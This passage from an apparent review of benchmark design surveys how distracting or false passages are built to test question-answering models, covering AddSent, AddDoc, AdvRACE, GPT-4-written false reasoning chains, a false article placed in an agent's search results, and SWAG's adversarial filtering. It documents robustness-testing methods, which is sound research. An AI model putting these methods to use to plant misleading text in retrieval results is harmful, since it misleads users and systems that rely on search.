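| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent items | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse items | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSent relied much more on the distractor's position than on its fake answer. Moving the distractor from the end of the passage to the start lowered the model's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another five. The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored about the same wherever the distractor appeared.

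Placing the distractor in the middle of every training paragraph worked nearly as well as placing it at random. Averaged over tests with the distractor at the start and at the end, middle placement scored 74.5 and random placement 76.9. Always placing it first in training gave 70.0, and always placing it last gave 65.8. Wang and Bansal explain that because paragraphs differ in length, the position of a middle sentence varies whether counted from the start or the end, so the model can't learn to discard a sentence at a fixed position, such as the last one.

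Their results show that varying the rules removes the cues the builder has thought of. But every test set in the table still uses AddSent's method of altering a question, so a model could do well on all of them by learning a feature shared by every AddSent sentence, regardless of the sentence's position or the answer it contains.

### A cue that variation did not remove

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports such a cue. The paper's benchmark, AdvRACE, alters RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and one of AdvRACE's four test sets adapts AddSent. The program replaces the nouns and numbers in the question with related words and one other word with its antonym. If it finds nothing to change, as happened for 28.9% of the questions, it inserts "not". It then joins the altered question to one of the wrong options and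 inserts the result at a random point in the passage. It repeats the process with different replacement words and another wrong option.

In one question, a boy named Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson, a town councilor, to do something, and the correct option is to provide money for a skateboard park. In one of the added sentences, Zimmerman was trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison, and the sentence ends with the wrong option about building an art centre for children.

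These tests used a newer generation of readers, which had learned from large amounts of general text before any training on questions. They did better than the systems of 2017, but all of them lost accuracy:

| Reader | Original accuracy (%) | With added sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5 | 25.5 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 54.1 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 62.3 |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 69.2 |

BERT fell to the level of guessing, which is 25% with four options per question. Models with higher original scores lost less. On a sample of 50 altered questions, human annotators judged 98% to be answerable and got 89.8% right, compared with 100% on the original questions. Si and colleagues attributed the human errors to ordinary misreadings of the passage.

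They then retrained RoBERTa with altered items added to its training data, and its accuracy on the altered test rose from 62.3% to 88.0%. The retrained model scored lower on the original test, at 82.1%, which is suspicious because added distractors should not make a question easier.

To find out what the retrained model had learned, Si and colleagues added the unaltered question, joined to its correct answer, to the passage. This practically tells the reader what to choose, and RoBERTa without the extra training got 95.8% of these items right. The retrained model got 19.7%, which is worse than guessing.

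The retrained model had apparently learned that when a sentence in the passage looks like the question, the option next to it is wrong. It learned this from the template itself. The two cues that Wang and Bansal removed could not have taught it this, because the position was random and the fake answers came from each item's own options. Wang and Bansal did not test with the cue reversed, so some of the improvement from AddSentDiverse may have the same explanation.

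Training on these items also did not improve accuracy on most other kinds of alteration. RoBERTa's accuracy fell slightly on passages with misspelled keywords (from 69.4% to 67.5%) and on questions with wrong options that a program had extracted from the passage (from 48.8% to 47.0%).

Researchers still present high scores after training on a template as evidence of robustness. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained ELECTRA, a small pretrained model, on a mixture of 80% SuQAD questions and 20% AddSent items. Exact match on AddSent rose from 68.90 to 88.43, 1.5 points below the score on ordinary questions. But they trained and tested on the same template, and they leave tests on other adversarial datasets to future work. Given Si and colleagues' experiment, a result like this can't show whether the model reads carefully or has learned to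 spot AddSent sentences.

The pattern also holds outside rule-written text. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports that models trained with randomly sampled documents in their context were robust to that type of noise in testing, but not necessarily to other changes in the retrieved text.

### Copying the gold passage

AddSent's single sentences suit SQuAD, where one paragraph holds the answer. HotpotQA needed a different kind of distractor, because its questions are supposed to require two passages but its original distractors often let a reader answer from just one. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, sampled 50 of its bridge questions and found this shortcut in 26.

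One question is about the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. One gold passage identifies the company as Tata Consultancy Services, and another places its headquarters in Mumbai. None of the distractors mentions a headquarters, so a reader can answer by searching for that word, without learning who employed Warrier.

AddDoc closes the shortcut by adding a passage about another organization's headquarters. It makes this passage out of the gold one:

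1. The program copies the gold passage that contains the answer.
2. It replaces the answer throughout the copy, choosing from the ten nearest words in GloVe and skipping any that are spelled too much like the original. "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi". In a longer answer it changes a single word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender". If no nearby word is suitable, it takes the answer to another question at random.
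3. It replaces the copy's title, here the name of the company, with the title of a randomly chosen passage from elsewhere in the dataset. If the title of the other gold passage occurs in the copy, the program replaces that too.
4. It finds a real passage that mentions the new title and adds it to the context as well. Every addition takes the place of one of the original distractors, so the number of passages stays the same.

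The third step, replacing the company's name, keeps the item valid. In the earlier notation for scope and value, the gold passage is ⟨TCS, Mumbai⟩. After the second step the copy is ⟨TCS, Delhi⟩, which contradicts the gold passage, and a reader could follow a complete chain from Warrier to TCS to Delhi. The third step changes the copy to ⟨another entity, Delhi⟩. A reader who only looks for a headquarters could still answer Delhi, but nothing connects the copy to Warrier.

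This works only if the title is the sole link between the two gold passages. If another name also connected them, the false chain would remain. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 finished items and found no contradictions, so the assumption seems to hold for nearly all of HotpotQA. Anyone applying AddDoc to another dataset would have to check it again.

The fourth step guards against the problem that had undermined AddSent. Without it, a random title would appear nowhere else in the context, and a model trained on such items could learn to ignore any passage with an isolated title. Models trained without this step did equally well on a test that included it, so they had apparently not learned to use this cue. Jiang and Bansal kept the step in case later models did.

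They left HotpotQA's comparison questions, about 21% of the development set, unchanged because answering them already requires both passages. They scored answers by exact match because F1 would have given the lures too much credit. For example, "World's Best Defender" shares two of its three words with the correct answer and would earn an F1 of 0.67.

### Results with AddDoc

For the main test, Jiang and Bansal randomly mixed in four altered copies of each gold passage that contained the answer. They compared a strong baseline with their own reader, which was designed to focus on a different part of the question at each of two steps. They also trained a version of each model to mark the sentences that support its answer.

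| Reader | Trained on HotpotQA: original test | Trained on HotpotQA: AddDoc test | Trained with AddDoc items: original test | Trained with AddDoc items: AddDoc test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, marks evidence | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step reader | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step reader, marks evidence | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

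The baseline lost 15.65 points, and in 96.3% of the cases where its answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer included text from an altered copy. It had been relying on the shortcut, as Jiang and Bansal suspected. When the baseline also had to mark the supporting sentences, it lost only 9.12 points, even without AddDoc training. This makes sense if the extra task forces a model to look for the passage about Warrier.

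Training on AddDoc items brought the baseline's score back up to 37.65, recovering about 70% of what it had lost. Min and colleagues' one-paragraph reader recovered a similar share, two thirds, when they retrained it on reader-chosen distractors, even though it could not have learned to combine paragraphs. Part of the baseline's recovery may not come from learning to combine paragraphs either.

Jiang and Bansal's further tests don't settle the matter, because they changed only the position and number of the altered copies, which still came from the same rules. Moving the copies to the front of the context made no difference (37.72), so the models had not learned to rely on position, and doubling the copies to eight lowered the baseline's score to 34.14. Neither test included anything like AddSentMod's new fake answers or Si and colleagues' reversed cue.

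A randomly chosen title may not suit the text it is attached to, so a description of a software company may appear under the name of a film or a village. This mismatch may well be a usable cue, since a reader could learn to distrust such passages. The model that Trivedi and colleagues trained to find gold passages without seeing the question would be a good way to check for this.

Like Min and colleagues, Jiang and Bansal found multi-hop questions that adding distractors cannot fix. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. A single passage on *The Babadook* names the director and producers and says the film was her debut, so no added passage can make a second hop necessary without contradicting it. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last part of a multi-hop question general, as in "What government position", because another passage can easily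 mention a different position. A detailed final clause matches the gold passage too closely.

AddDoc dates from a time when reading-comprehension models were trained on a particular dataset. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) found that it no longer lowered the scores of the three large language models they tested.

### What rules are still good for

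Once someone has written the rules, producing distractors costs little. Crowdwork was the expensive part of AddSent, and AdvRACE and AddDoc do without it, so people only check a sample. Rules also make errors easy to trace. When "Islamic" replaced "Muslim", Jia and Liang could see which step was responsible, and a builder could fix the error throughout the test by excluding near-synonyms from the replacements.

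The greatest advantage of editing rules is control, and *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much control is possible. Its benchmark, GSM-DC, consists of arithmetic word problems, so it does not test reading comprehension in the usual sense. Each problem starts as a graph in which the nodes are quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and the links show which quantities depend on which. A program marks the path that leads to the answer, then adds irrelevant quantities that may depend on those along the path but never affect them. Templates turn the graph into sentences.

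The added sentences therefore can't change the answer, and no one has to check them for contradictions. The program can also vary how many it adds while keeping everything else fixed. On five-step problems, raising the number of irrelevant quantities from one to fifteen cut the share of solutions with every step correct from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1 and from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta. Final-answer accuracy fell less. Simple templates can still distract models much stronger than those of 2017, at least in arithmetic.

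Editing rules give this control but produce text that few people would write. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) argue that synthetic alterations poorly reflect how real text changes, so they test models on revised versions of passages from Wikipedia's edit histories instead. Their objection matters most when a score is supposed to predict how a model will handle search results, and less when the aim is to find out whether a model can distinguish NBC from ABC.

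The regularity of rule-written distractors is a more serious weakness, because it matters more as a test becomes popular and its items, or similar ones, enter training data. A builder can check for it by training a model on the rule's output and then testing that model on items where the suspected cue points to the right answer, as Si and colleagues did.

Recent work still swaps details but uses a language model to write the passages. For multi-hop questions, *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) has a model replace each link in a chain of facts with another entity of the same type and write a new paragraph around it. *PrismRAG* (2025) makes training distractors by having a model change the names and times in a gold passage.

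## Generating distractor passages with language models

In 2024, Bhuiya and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 AddDoc items. Llama-2-13B's F1 score rose from 50.3 on the original questions to 51.7 on the altered ones, Llama-2-70B's rose from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B's stayed at 58.0.

These models still took shortcuts. When the passage linking the two steps of a question was missing, Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on a similar set with nothing removed. AddDoc may have been too easy to recognize as false, because nothing connects its altered copy to the subject of the question. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore built a complete chain of false evidence. One invented passage leads from the question to a wrong intermediate answer, and another leads from there to a wrong final answer.

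### Building a wrong chain

The missing connection was also what kept AddDoc's items valid. A false chain that starts from the question's own subject needs some other flaw, or it would simply contradict the gold passages. The flaw here is one changed detail. Bhuiya and colleagues illustrate the method with a question that asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. One gold passage says that this hockey team played its home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and the other gives the arena's capacity as 4,000, with 3,677 seated. The procedure is:

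1. Split the question in two. The first part asks which arena the team played its home games in, and the second asks how many people the Colisée can seat. For 1,000 HotpotQA questions, people had already checked such splits.
2. Find a detail to change. A program parses the grammar, sets aside the thing asked about ("arena"), and looks for a word that modifies something else. Here it finds "home", which modifies "games". It changes modifiers because replacing the noun itself often produces nonsense.
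3. Replace the detail. If it is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type. Otherwise RoBERTa, an older language model, fills in the blank, and the program considers its ten likeliest words. "Home" becomes "playoff".
4. Hide the linking answer, so that the second part reads "How many people can [answer] seat?"
5. Give both parts to GPT-4. It invents an answer to the first, Maple Leaf Arena, and writes a passage about the team's playoff games there. It then puts Maple Leaf Arena into the second part, invents an answer to that, and writes a passage in which the arena seats 4,500.

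A replacement word has to meet three thresholds, which Bhuiya and colleagues set by trial. The altered question must have a cosine similarity to the original below 0.991, measured by a sentence-embedding model. The new word's similarity to the old one must be below 0.4, and RoBERTa must give the new sentence a probability above 0.001. The first two thresholds reject near-synonyms, such as AddSent's replacement of "Muslim" with "Islamic", and the third rejects nonsense.

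Each invented passage replaces one of HotpotQA's eight original distractors, so the reader still gets two gold passages and eight distractors. The invented passages are also shorter on average (81 words, against 96 for the originals), so a longer context can't explain a drop in score.

### How the models of 2024 did

With invented passages added, GPT-3.5 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1. Longformer, a smaller model that Bhuiya and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, fell from 82.1 to 62.2, and the three open models lost between 12 and 20 points. GPT-4 did better in a smaller test of 250 questions, but it lost 7 points with two invented passages (87.1 to 79.9) and 14 with four (91.1 to 77.0). Taking the most common of several sampled answers helped the Llama models only slightly.

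The passages varied in ways that allow some comparisons. This table gives the F1 points that each reader lost, rounded to whole numbers:

| Reader | Two passages | Four passages | Linked | Unlinked | Second step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 11 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 18 | 25 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama-2-70B | 12 | 21 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 35 | 24 | 25 | 16 |
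| Longformer | 15 | 34 | 18 | 23 | 24 |

Every reader model's score fell more with four passages than with two. With four, GPT-3.5's score fell 45%, from 78.5 to 43.1.

"Linked" passages come from the same pair of altered sub-questions, like the two about Maple Leaf Arena. "Unlinked" passages come from different pairs, so one might describe playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena and another the seating of a different arena. In the last column, every invented passage answers a version of the second sub-question, so the passages give conflicting seating figures but no false account of where the team played.

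### Whether the link does the damage

Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that complete false chains are harder for language models than passages that only resemble the gold ones. The results mostly support this in direction. Performance dropped more with linked passages for all three open models, and it dropped less for all four language models when the passages covered only the second step.

Unlinked distractor passages caused about four fifths as much performance loss as linked ones for Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2-70B, and just under half as much for Llama-2-13B. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with unlinked passages. Fluent passages that nearly answered parts of the question were therefore enough to cause most of the loss in three of the four models, without a chain linking them.

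The second-step comparison is also weaker than it looks, because its comparison scores match the overall averages and so seem to pool linked and unlinked passages. It does support the claim that a false passage about the first step adds to the harm. GPT-3.5 lost 24 or 25 points with such passages, whether or not they were linked, and 16 points without them.

These differences also have no margins of error, and the columns are based on different questions. Llama-2-13B's original score was 47.3 on the questions with linked passages and 43.6 on those with unlinked ones. Both problems matter because the gaps between conditions are only three or four points. A cleaner test would use the same question and the same two passages, renaming Maple Leaf Arena in just one of them.

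AddDoc offers another rough comparison because it also adds only second-step passages. It did not lower the open models' scores, while GPT-4's second-step passages lowered them by 8 to 16 points. The questions and baseline scores differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the improvement came from better-written distractors. AddDoc puts a random title on a copied text, whereas GPT-4 writes a passage that makes sense under its own title and closely follows the question.

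Resemblance isn't always this harmful, however. When Wang and colleagues put a true but out-of-scope passage beside the gold one, models almost never chose the lure. Each model had already answered these questions correctly without any text, so memory could have helped. When given the out-of-scope passage without the gold one, they chose the lure in 29.3% of cases. The gold passage also answered the whole question by itself. No single passage does this for a two-step question, so a similar passage may be more likely to mislead models there.

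Longformer, unlike the language models, scored lower with unlinked passages than with linked ones, and lower still when all of them imitated the second step. This would be expected of a model that looks for the passage most similar to an answer, because this arrangement gives it the most such passages to choose from. Results from models trained on one dataset therefore do not reliably predict which distractors will mislead a general language model.

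### When the wrong chain might be right

The changed word in the Lewiston item doesn't rule out the distractor's answer. The false chain is out of scope only if playoff games are not home games, and a team normally plays some of its playoff games at home. Someone who reads that the Maineiacs played playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena could reasonably take it for a second home arena. The item is still usable because a gold passage explicitly identifies where the team played its home games, which makes the reference answer better supported.

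None of the three thresholds would catch this, because they measure how similar two words are, and "home" and "playoff" are different enough to pass. The relevant test is whether both words can be true of the same game.

Changing a name is usually safer. Another question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The gold passages lead to *Spy Hunter* and Adam Dawes, while the invented ones lead to *Road Blaster* and Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered Jonathan Fields, even though *Road Blaster* doesn't fit the question because the invented passage credits Atari as its developer.

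The checks by Bhuiya and colleagues show the same contrast. They read all 132 items in which the changed detail was not a name and discarded 13, about one in ten, for contradictions. They also read 100 of the 547 items with a changed name and found no contradictions, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 16 of the 547.

Bhuiya and colleagues also gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the relevant lines from the gold and invented passages and chose from four or five options. The participants averaged 70.6%, and for 95.9% of the questions at least one of them chose the right answer. For five questions, two participants reported a contradiction, and the researchers agreed about one. Nobody answered the questions without the invented passages, so there is nothing to compare 70.6% with, and the researchers overstate the result when they call it strong evidence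 that the invented passages don't affect people.

Bhuiya and colleagues say there is "no formal guarantee" against contradictions, but undetected ones probably don't explain the models' losses. If they did, the losses should be much larger on items without a changed name, where contradictions are more likely. GPT-3.5 lost 25 points on these items and 23 on items with a changed name. This difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences for Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2-70B.

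### What the prompts require and forbid

Later benchmarks use models to write widely different kinds of text. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models weigh search results and decide whether to search further. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds existing multi-hop questions around invented people and places. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) simulates months of company email. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) places a single false article at the top of an AI agent's first search results.

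| Source | The added text must | The added text must not |
|---|---|---|
| Bhuiya and colleagues | Answer the altered sub-questions with invented names, in the style of a Wikipedia article of 75–100 words | Contradict the supporting passages, use either of two forbidden answers, or reveal that it is invented |
| Lee and colleagues | Be long, match the question's topic and style, and echo its details or typical mistakes | Change the correct answer, make another answer correct, or restate the question or answer |
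| Yao and colleagues | Differ from the evidence on a point that the question specifies | Differ on a point that the question leaves open |
| Yun and colleagues | Support a chain that leaves the correct one at a chosen step, with entities of the same type | Repeat the original relation at the altered steps |
| Tao and colleagues | State every planned fact of a rival chain, with the planned names | Add unplanned relations or rule out the rival answer explicitly |
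| Sutradhar and colleagues | Be routine mail, a mistake that someone later corrects, or mail about a similarly named project | Change any reference answer |
| *The Synthetic Web* | Contradict the truth in detail, for example with made-up statistics or quotations | (No ban on contradiction) |

Lee and colleagues ask the model for a text that is plausible yet "orthogonal" to the question, without specifying how to write it. They say the model receives both the question and the correct answer, but their printed prompt has a slot only for the question. A builder should supply both, because without the answer, the model can't reliably avoid including it. They used this prompt for reasoning and alignment tasks. For their reading tasks, including MuSiQue, they kept the hard negatives that came with the datasets, so generated text did not cause Gemini-2.5-Pro's steep fall on MuSiQue.

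Yao and colleagues' rule is more useful because it specifies what makes a passage wrong. For a question about the accounting boundary in ISO 14064-1:2018, a document on the 2006 edition is a sound distractor because the question specifies the edition. If the question had said only "ISO 14064-1", the same document would have been a fair source for an answer. Their generator must also record the point of difference for every distractor, so a reviewer can check it.

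The Lewiston item satisfies this rule because the question specifies home games, so the rule needs a second condition, that the two values exclude each other. The edition years 2006 and 2018 meet this condition, but "playoff" and "home" don't, because a game can be both.

In another of their examples, the question is how many teams qualified for the 2026 World Cup "according to FIFA's official statistics", and the distractor is a sports blog that gives the number as 32. The blog contradicts the evidence about the same tournament, and the reader can safely reject it only because the question specifies FIFA's statistics. Such an item tests whether the reader follows the named source. *The Synthetic Web* includes no such phrase and measures whether an agent believes a false article when truthful ones are available.

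Sutradhar and colleagues fix all the reference answers before they generate any distractor emails. After generation, a model compares each thread in which a mistake is corrected, and each similarly named project, with the original answer. Routine mail, such as out-of-office replies, skips this check. Sutradhar and colleagues say that fixing the answers first preserves them by construction, but the check is what protects them, because an email written later can still change what the whole collection supports, for instance by reporting a different outcome for the same project.

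### Planning the facts before the prose

Tao and colleagues plan the correct and rival chains as separate facts before a model turns them into sentences, because a contradiction is easier to spot in a list of facts than in a finished article. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which Harbor Museum displays, and Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A reader asked about the son's manuscript has to tell son from nephew, because both manuscripts are displayed in museums. The procedure records where each fact appears in the text and removes ambiguous rival chains.

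*MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems for language models, uses a similar order for its long chains. A model first proposes chains of short statements, each a single sentence of at most about 16 words that connects two items. The next phase checks the chains for conflicts and excessive similarity, and the distractors come last. Comparing the chains before adding more text makes sense because two chains that are each sound can still conflict when they share a context.

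Planning also helps with a problem in the Lewiston design, which pairs a correct chain about a real arena with a false chain about an invented one. A model that learned about the Colisée in training can answer without reading the passages, or favor it over an unfamiliar name. Both Tao et al. and Yun et al. avoid this by inventing the entities in both chains. When Yun et al. tested Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-7B without the passages, neither produced an exact match.

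A reader could also learn to tell distractors from gold passages by their style if a model wrote the distractors and people wrote the gold passages. *DeepStress* (2026), which generates documents for testing search agents, warns that such text may be cleaner and less diverse than real search results. Yun and colleagues make the two harder to tell apart by having a model rewrite the gold evidence too, but they still list stylistic traces as a limitation. Training a model to find the gold passages without the question, as Trivedi and colleagues did for MuSiQue, would show whether a cue remains.

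### Newer models on wrong chains

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues tested three recent models on 300 of the items by Bhuiya and colleagues, each with two linked passages and a changed name. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86.7%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max both scored 88.3%. The same models scored between 80.7% and 82.3% on a separate sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions. Because the samples contain different questions and there is no score for the 300 items without the false chains, the false chains could still have lowered the scores slightly. A loss as large as GPT-3.5's is very unlikely, since the models would have had to score above 100% without the false chains.

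High accuracy doesn't make these items useless. Tao and colleagues also removed the evidence for one step at a time and counted how often the reader then failed. For each of the n questions that a reader answers correctly with the full text, let Hᵢ be the set of steps, and let Dᵢₕ be 1 if the reader is still correct after losing the evidence for step h, and 0 otherwise. Their measure, the behavioral necessity rate, is

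BNR = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|Hᵢ|) Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

A two-step question counts as 1 if the model fails when either passage is removed, and as 0.5 if it fails for only one of the two removals. The average over the three models was 16.6% on HotpotQA and 48.9% on the items with false chains.

Removing a gold passage leaves the false chain as the only complete one in the text, so a model may follow it even if it could have answered without the missing passage. The higher rate is good evidence that these answers don't come from memory or a shortcut that nothing can override, but weaker evidence that the model used every step when all the gold passages were present.

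Rival chains can still lower scores if they are similar enough to the correct chain. Tao and colleagues compared contexts with and without rival chains on 73 rebuilt MuSiQue questions. "Strict" chains break only one required relation and keep the rest of the question's structure, while "flexible" chains may break a later relation.

| Average accuracy (%) | No rival chains | Strict chains | Strict and flexible chains |
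|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models | 58.8 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Three current models | 93.0 | 87.9 | 82.8 |

GPT-4o, one of the earlier models, fell from 68.5% to 16.4% with both kinds. The current models, the three Flash and Max models above, each lost about 10 points, or seven or eight of the 73 questions. On the full set of 790 questions, between 64% and 70% of the current models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a planned false chain, so the chains did mislead them.

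The same construction looks much harder in long documents. On 216 questions with contexts of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5 scored 82.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, and the weakest of 16 models, Kimi K2.6, 26.1%. Only the MuSiQue questions were tested both with and without rival chains, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty in long documents comes from the chains and how much from finding facts in so much text.

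Yun and colleagues found a smaller effect on older models. They write one false chain for each step of a question, and each chain leaves the correct path at a different point. Adding the chains lowered exact match from 50.86 to 47.74 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 24.77 to 19.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the real facts with invented ones had already lowered these models' scores by 8 and 10 points, so most of the drop in their headline comparison with ordinary MuSiQue comes from the invented facts rather than the distractors. The size of the distractors' effect is also uncertain, because their main results list 44.27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on the full test, not 47.74.

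The instructions may explain part of the difference. Yun and colleagues ask for relations that are distinct in meaning from the originals, while Tao and colleagues ask for similar ones that narrowly miss the requirement. For example, a nephew is easier to mistake for a son than an employer is. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two tests also use different questions and scoring.

### Models misled by their own text

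A model can write distractors that mislead it. GPT-4 wrote the passages that lowered its score by 14 points. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the distracting documents for Lee and colleagues, and its score on BBEH-Mini, a set of logic problems, fell from 70.2 to 35.2. The model writing a distractor is told which answer to avoid, so it only has to produce something close to that answer. When the same model reads the passages, it isn't told which ones are false.

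It is unclear whether distractors mislead the model that wrote them more than they mislead other models. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 35 points on BBEH-Mini, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and 19 for gpt-oss-120b, but it also started with the highest score. Because only one model wrote the distractors, the effect of being tested on its own text can't be separated from other differences between the models. To separate them, several models would have to write distractors for the same questions, and each would have to be tested on all of them.

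There is less evidence that a weaker model can mislead a stronger one. In the closest case, the three models of 2026 showed no obvious drop in performance when tested on GPT-4's old passages. That may be because models have improved, or because changing one name in a two-step question is no longer subtle enough. A weaker model might be more misleading with a better plan, since the plan determines how close the passage comes to answering the question, and the model only has to put the plan into sentences.

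Some benchmark builders try to avoid bias by excluding the models that generated the data from the evaluation. Yao and colleagues generated their data with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, using different model families for the questions and the distractors, and evaluated neither model. But they tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same two developers. If models from one developer share tendencies in style or judgment, excluding only the exact versions that generated the text won't remove the bias.

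## Filtering candidates with a discriminator

A language model can write hundreds of candidate distractors for one question, but many will be useless, so benchmark builders often have another model choose among them. This model can be a discriminator, which tries to tell a candidate apart from the correct or human-written text, or a reader, which tries to answer the question with the candidate in its context. With a reader, the builder keeps the candidate if the answer is wrong.

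A candidate can pass either test and fail the other. A real paragraph on Napoleon's cavalry that mentions no colors should get past a discriminator because a person wrote it, but it has no lure. A builder who uses only a discriminator may therefore end up with distractors that don't mislead models. Conversely, the sentence about Jeff Dean misled BiDAF Ensemble, but a model trained on AddSent's output learned to recognize such sentences. Distractors chosen using only a reader may stop working once developers train on similar text.

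Trivedi and colleagues trained a discriminator to find gold paragraphs without the question, while Min and colleagues selected their distractors with a reader. Amiraz and colleagues also use a reader, Llama-3.1-8B, and measure how much a passage distracts it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of their passages, and a high distraction score doesn't show whether a model could recognize those passages as Claude's.

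*Sieve and Sage* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, mixes its generated passages with real search results to see how high a ranking model places them, and measures how much they lower a language model's accuracy. On medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% with contradicting passages and to 24.6% with another type that the study calls adversarial. The accuracy test serves as a reader filter. The ranking test shows that a search system would return the passage, but it doesn't replace a discriminator.

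### Adversarial filtering in SWAG

Adversarial filtering trains a new discriminator after each round of replacements. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *SWAG* to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. They filtered sentence endings rather than passages. The correct ending is usually the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll.

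The procedure is:

1. For each item, a language model writes 1,023 different endings. Nine of them are the current wrong answers, and the rest form a reserve.
2. A program splits the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains a discriminator on the training items to score the real ending above the wrong ones.
4. For each test item, it looks for wrong endings that the discriminator scores below the real one. It replaces two of these easy endings with reserve endings that score higher than the ones they replace.
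5. It makes a new random split, trains a new discriminator and repeats the process until the discriminator's accuracy settles.

Let x⁺ be the real ending, xⱼ a current wrong ending, xₖ a wrong ending in the reserve, and f(x) the discriminator's score for ending x. Then xⱼ is easy if f(x⁺) > f(xⱼ), and xₖ may replace it if f(xₖ) > f(xⱼ).

Here is one round with invented scores, and with three wrong endings instead of nine:

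| Ending | Score | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| A | 0.20 | Kept | Reserve |
| B | 0.55 | Kept | Reserve |
| C | 0.80 | Kept | Kept |
| D | 0.75 | Reserve | Kept |
| E | 0.60 | Reserve | Kept |
| F | 0.10 | Reserve | Reserve |

A and B score below 0.70, so they are easy, and D and E replace them. The correct ending previously outscored two of the three wrong endings and now outscores only E. E is still easy by the definition, but it is harder than A or B. A later round may replace it, although a new discriminator will have rescored every ending by then.

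The split matters because the discriminator never trains on the items it is about to filter. If it recognizes generated endings there, it must have learned a pattern that holds across items, such as a habit of ending early. Zellers and colleagues define their goal in these terms. A dataset D of N items is adversarial for a type of model f if the model does badly on each item after training on all the others:

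I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f trained on D without item i, item i)

L is the model's error on an item it did not train on. The filter replaces endings in rounds to make I, the average of these errors, as large as possible. This only approximates the maximum, because trying every combination of endings would be impossible.

Zellers and colleagues deliberately used discriminators that rely on style. One used the text's length and its predictability under a language model. Another averaged the vectors of the words in the second sentence, a third used short runs of words, and a fourth used the sequence of words, with all but the hundred most common replaced by their parts of speech. None of these features should reveal what happens next in a video. Filtering against the length and predictability model alone was not enough. After the other three were added, the combined discriminator's accuracy fell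 from about 60% to close to chance.

Near-chance accuracy shows that these four models could no longer find a useful pattern, but it doesn't establish that the endings were wrong. Crowdworkers rated a third of the surviving generated endings as likely continuations and 9.1% as gibberish. The filter cannot distinguish an ending that only resembles the real one in style from an ending that is just as good, because both score high. People therefore had to check every item after filtering.

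### Why a better discriminator was not enough

People answered 88% of SWAG's questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%. Within months, BERT scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how a model trained on books and Wikipedia had reached that score so quickly.

BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG when given only the four endings without the context, compared with 86.7% on the full items. Shuffling the words in each ending, with the context restored, lowered its score by less than ten points. With no context and shuffled words, it scored 60.4%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of SWAG's generated endings evidently still differed from the real captions in ways that the stylistic discriminators had missed but BERT could learn.

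Zellers and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to filter again with BERT as the discriminator. They first used endings from SWAG's old generator, a small language model of a kind that was already becoming outdated, and BERT's accuracy stayed near 75% however many rounds they ran. When they switched to endings from GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

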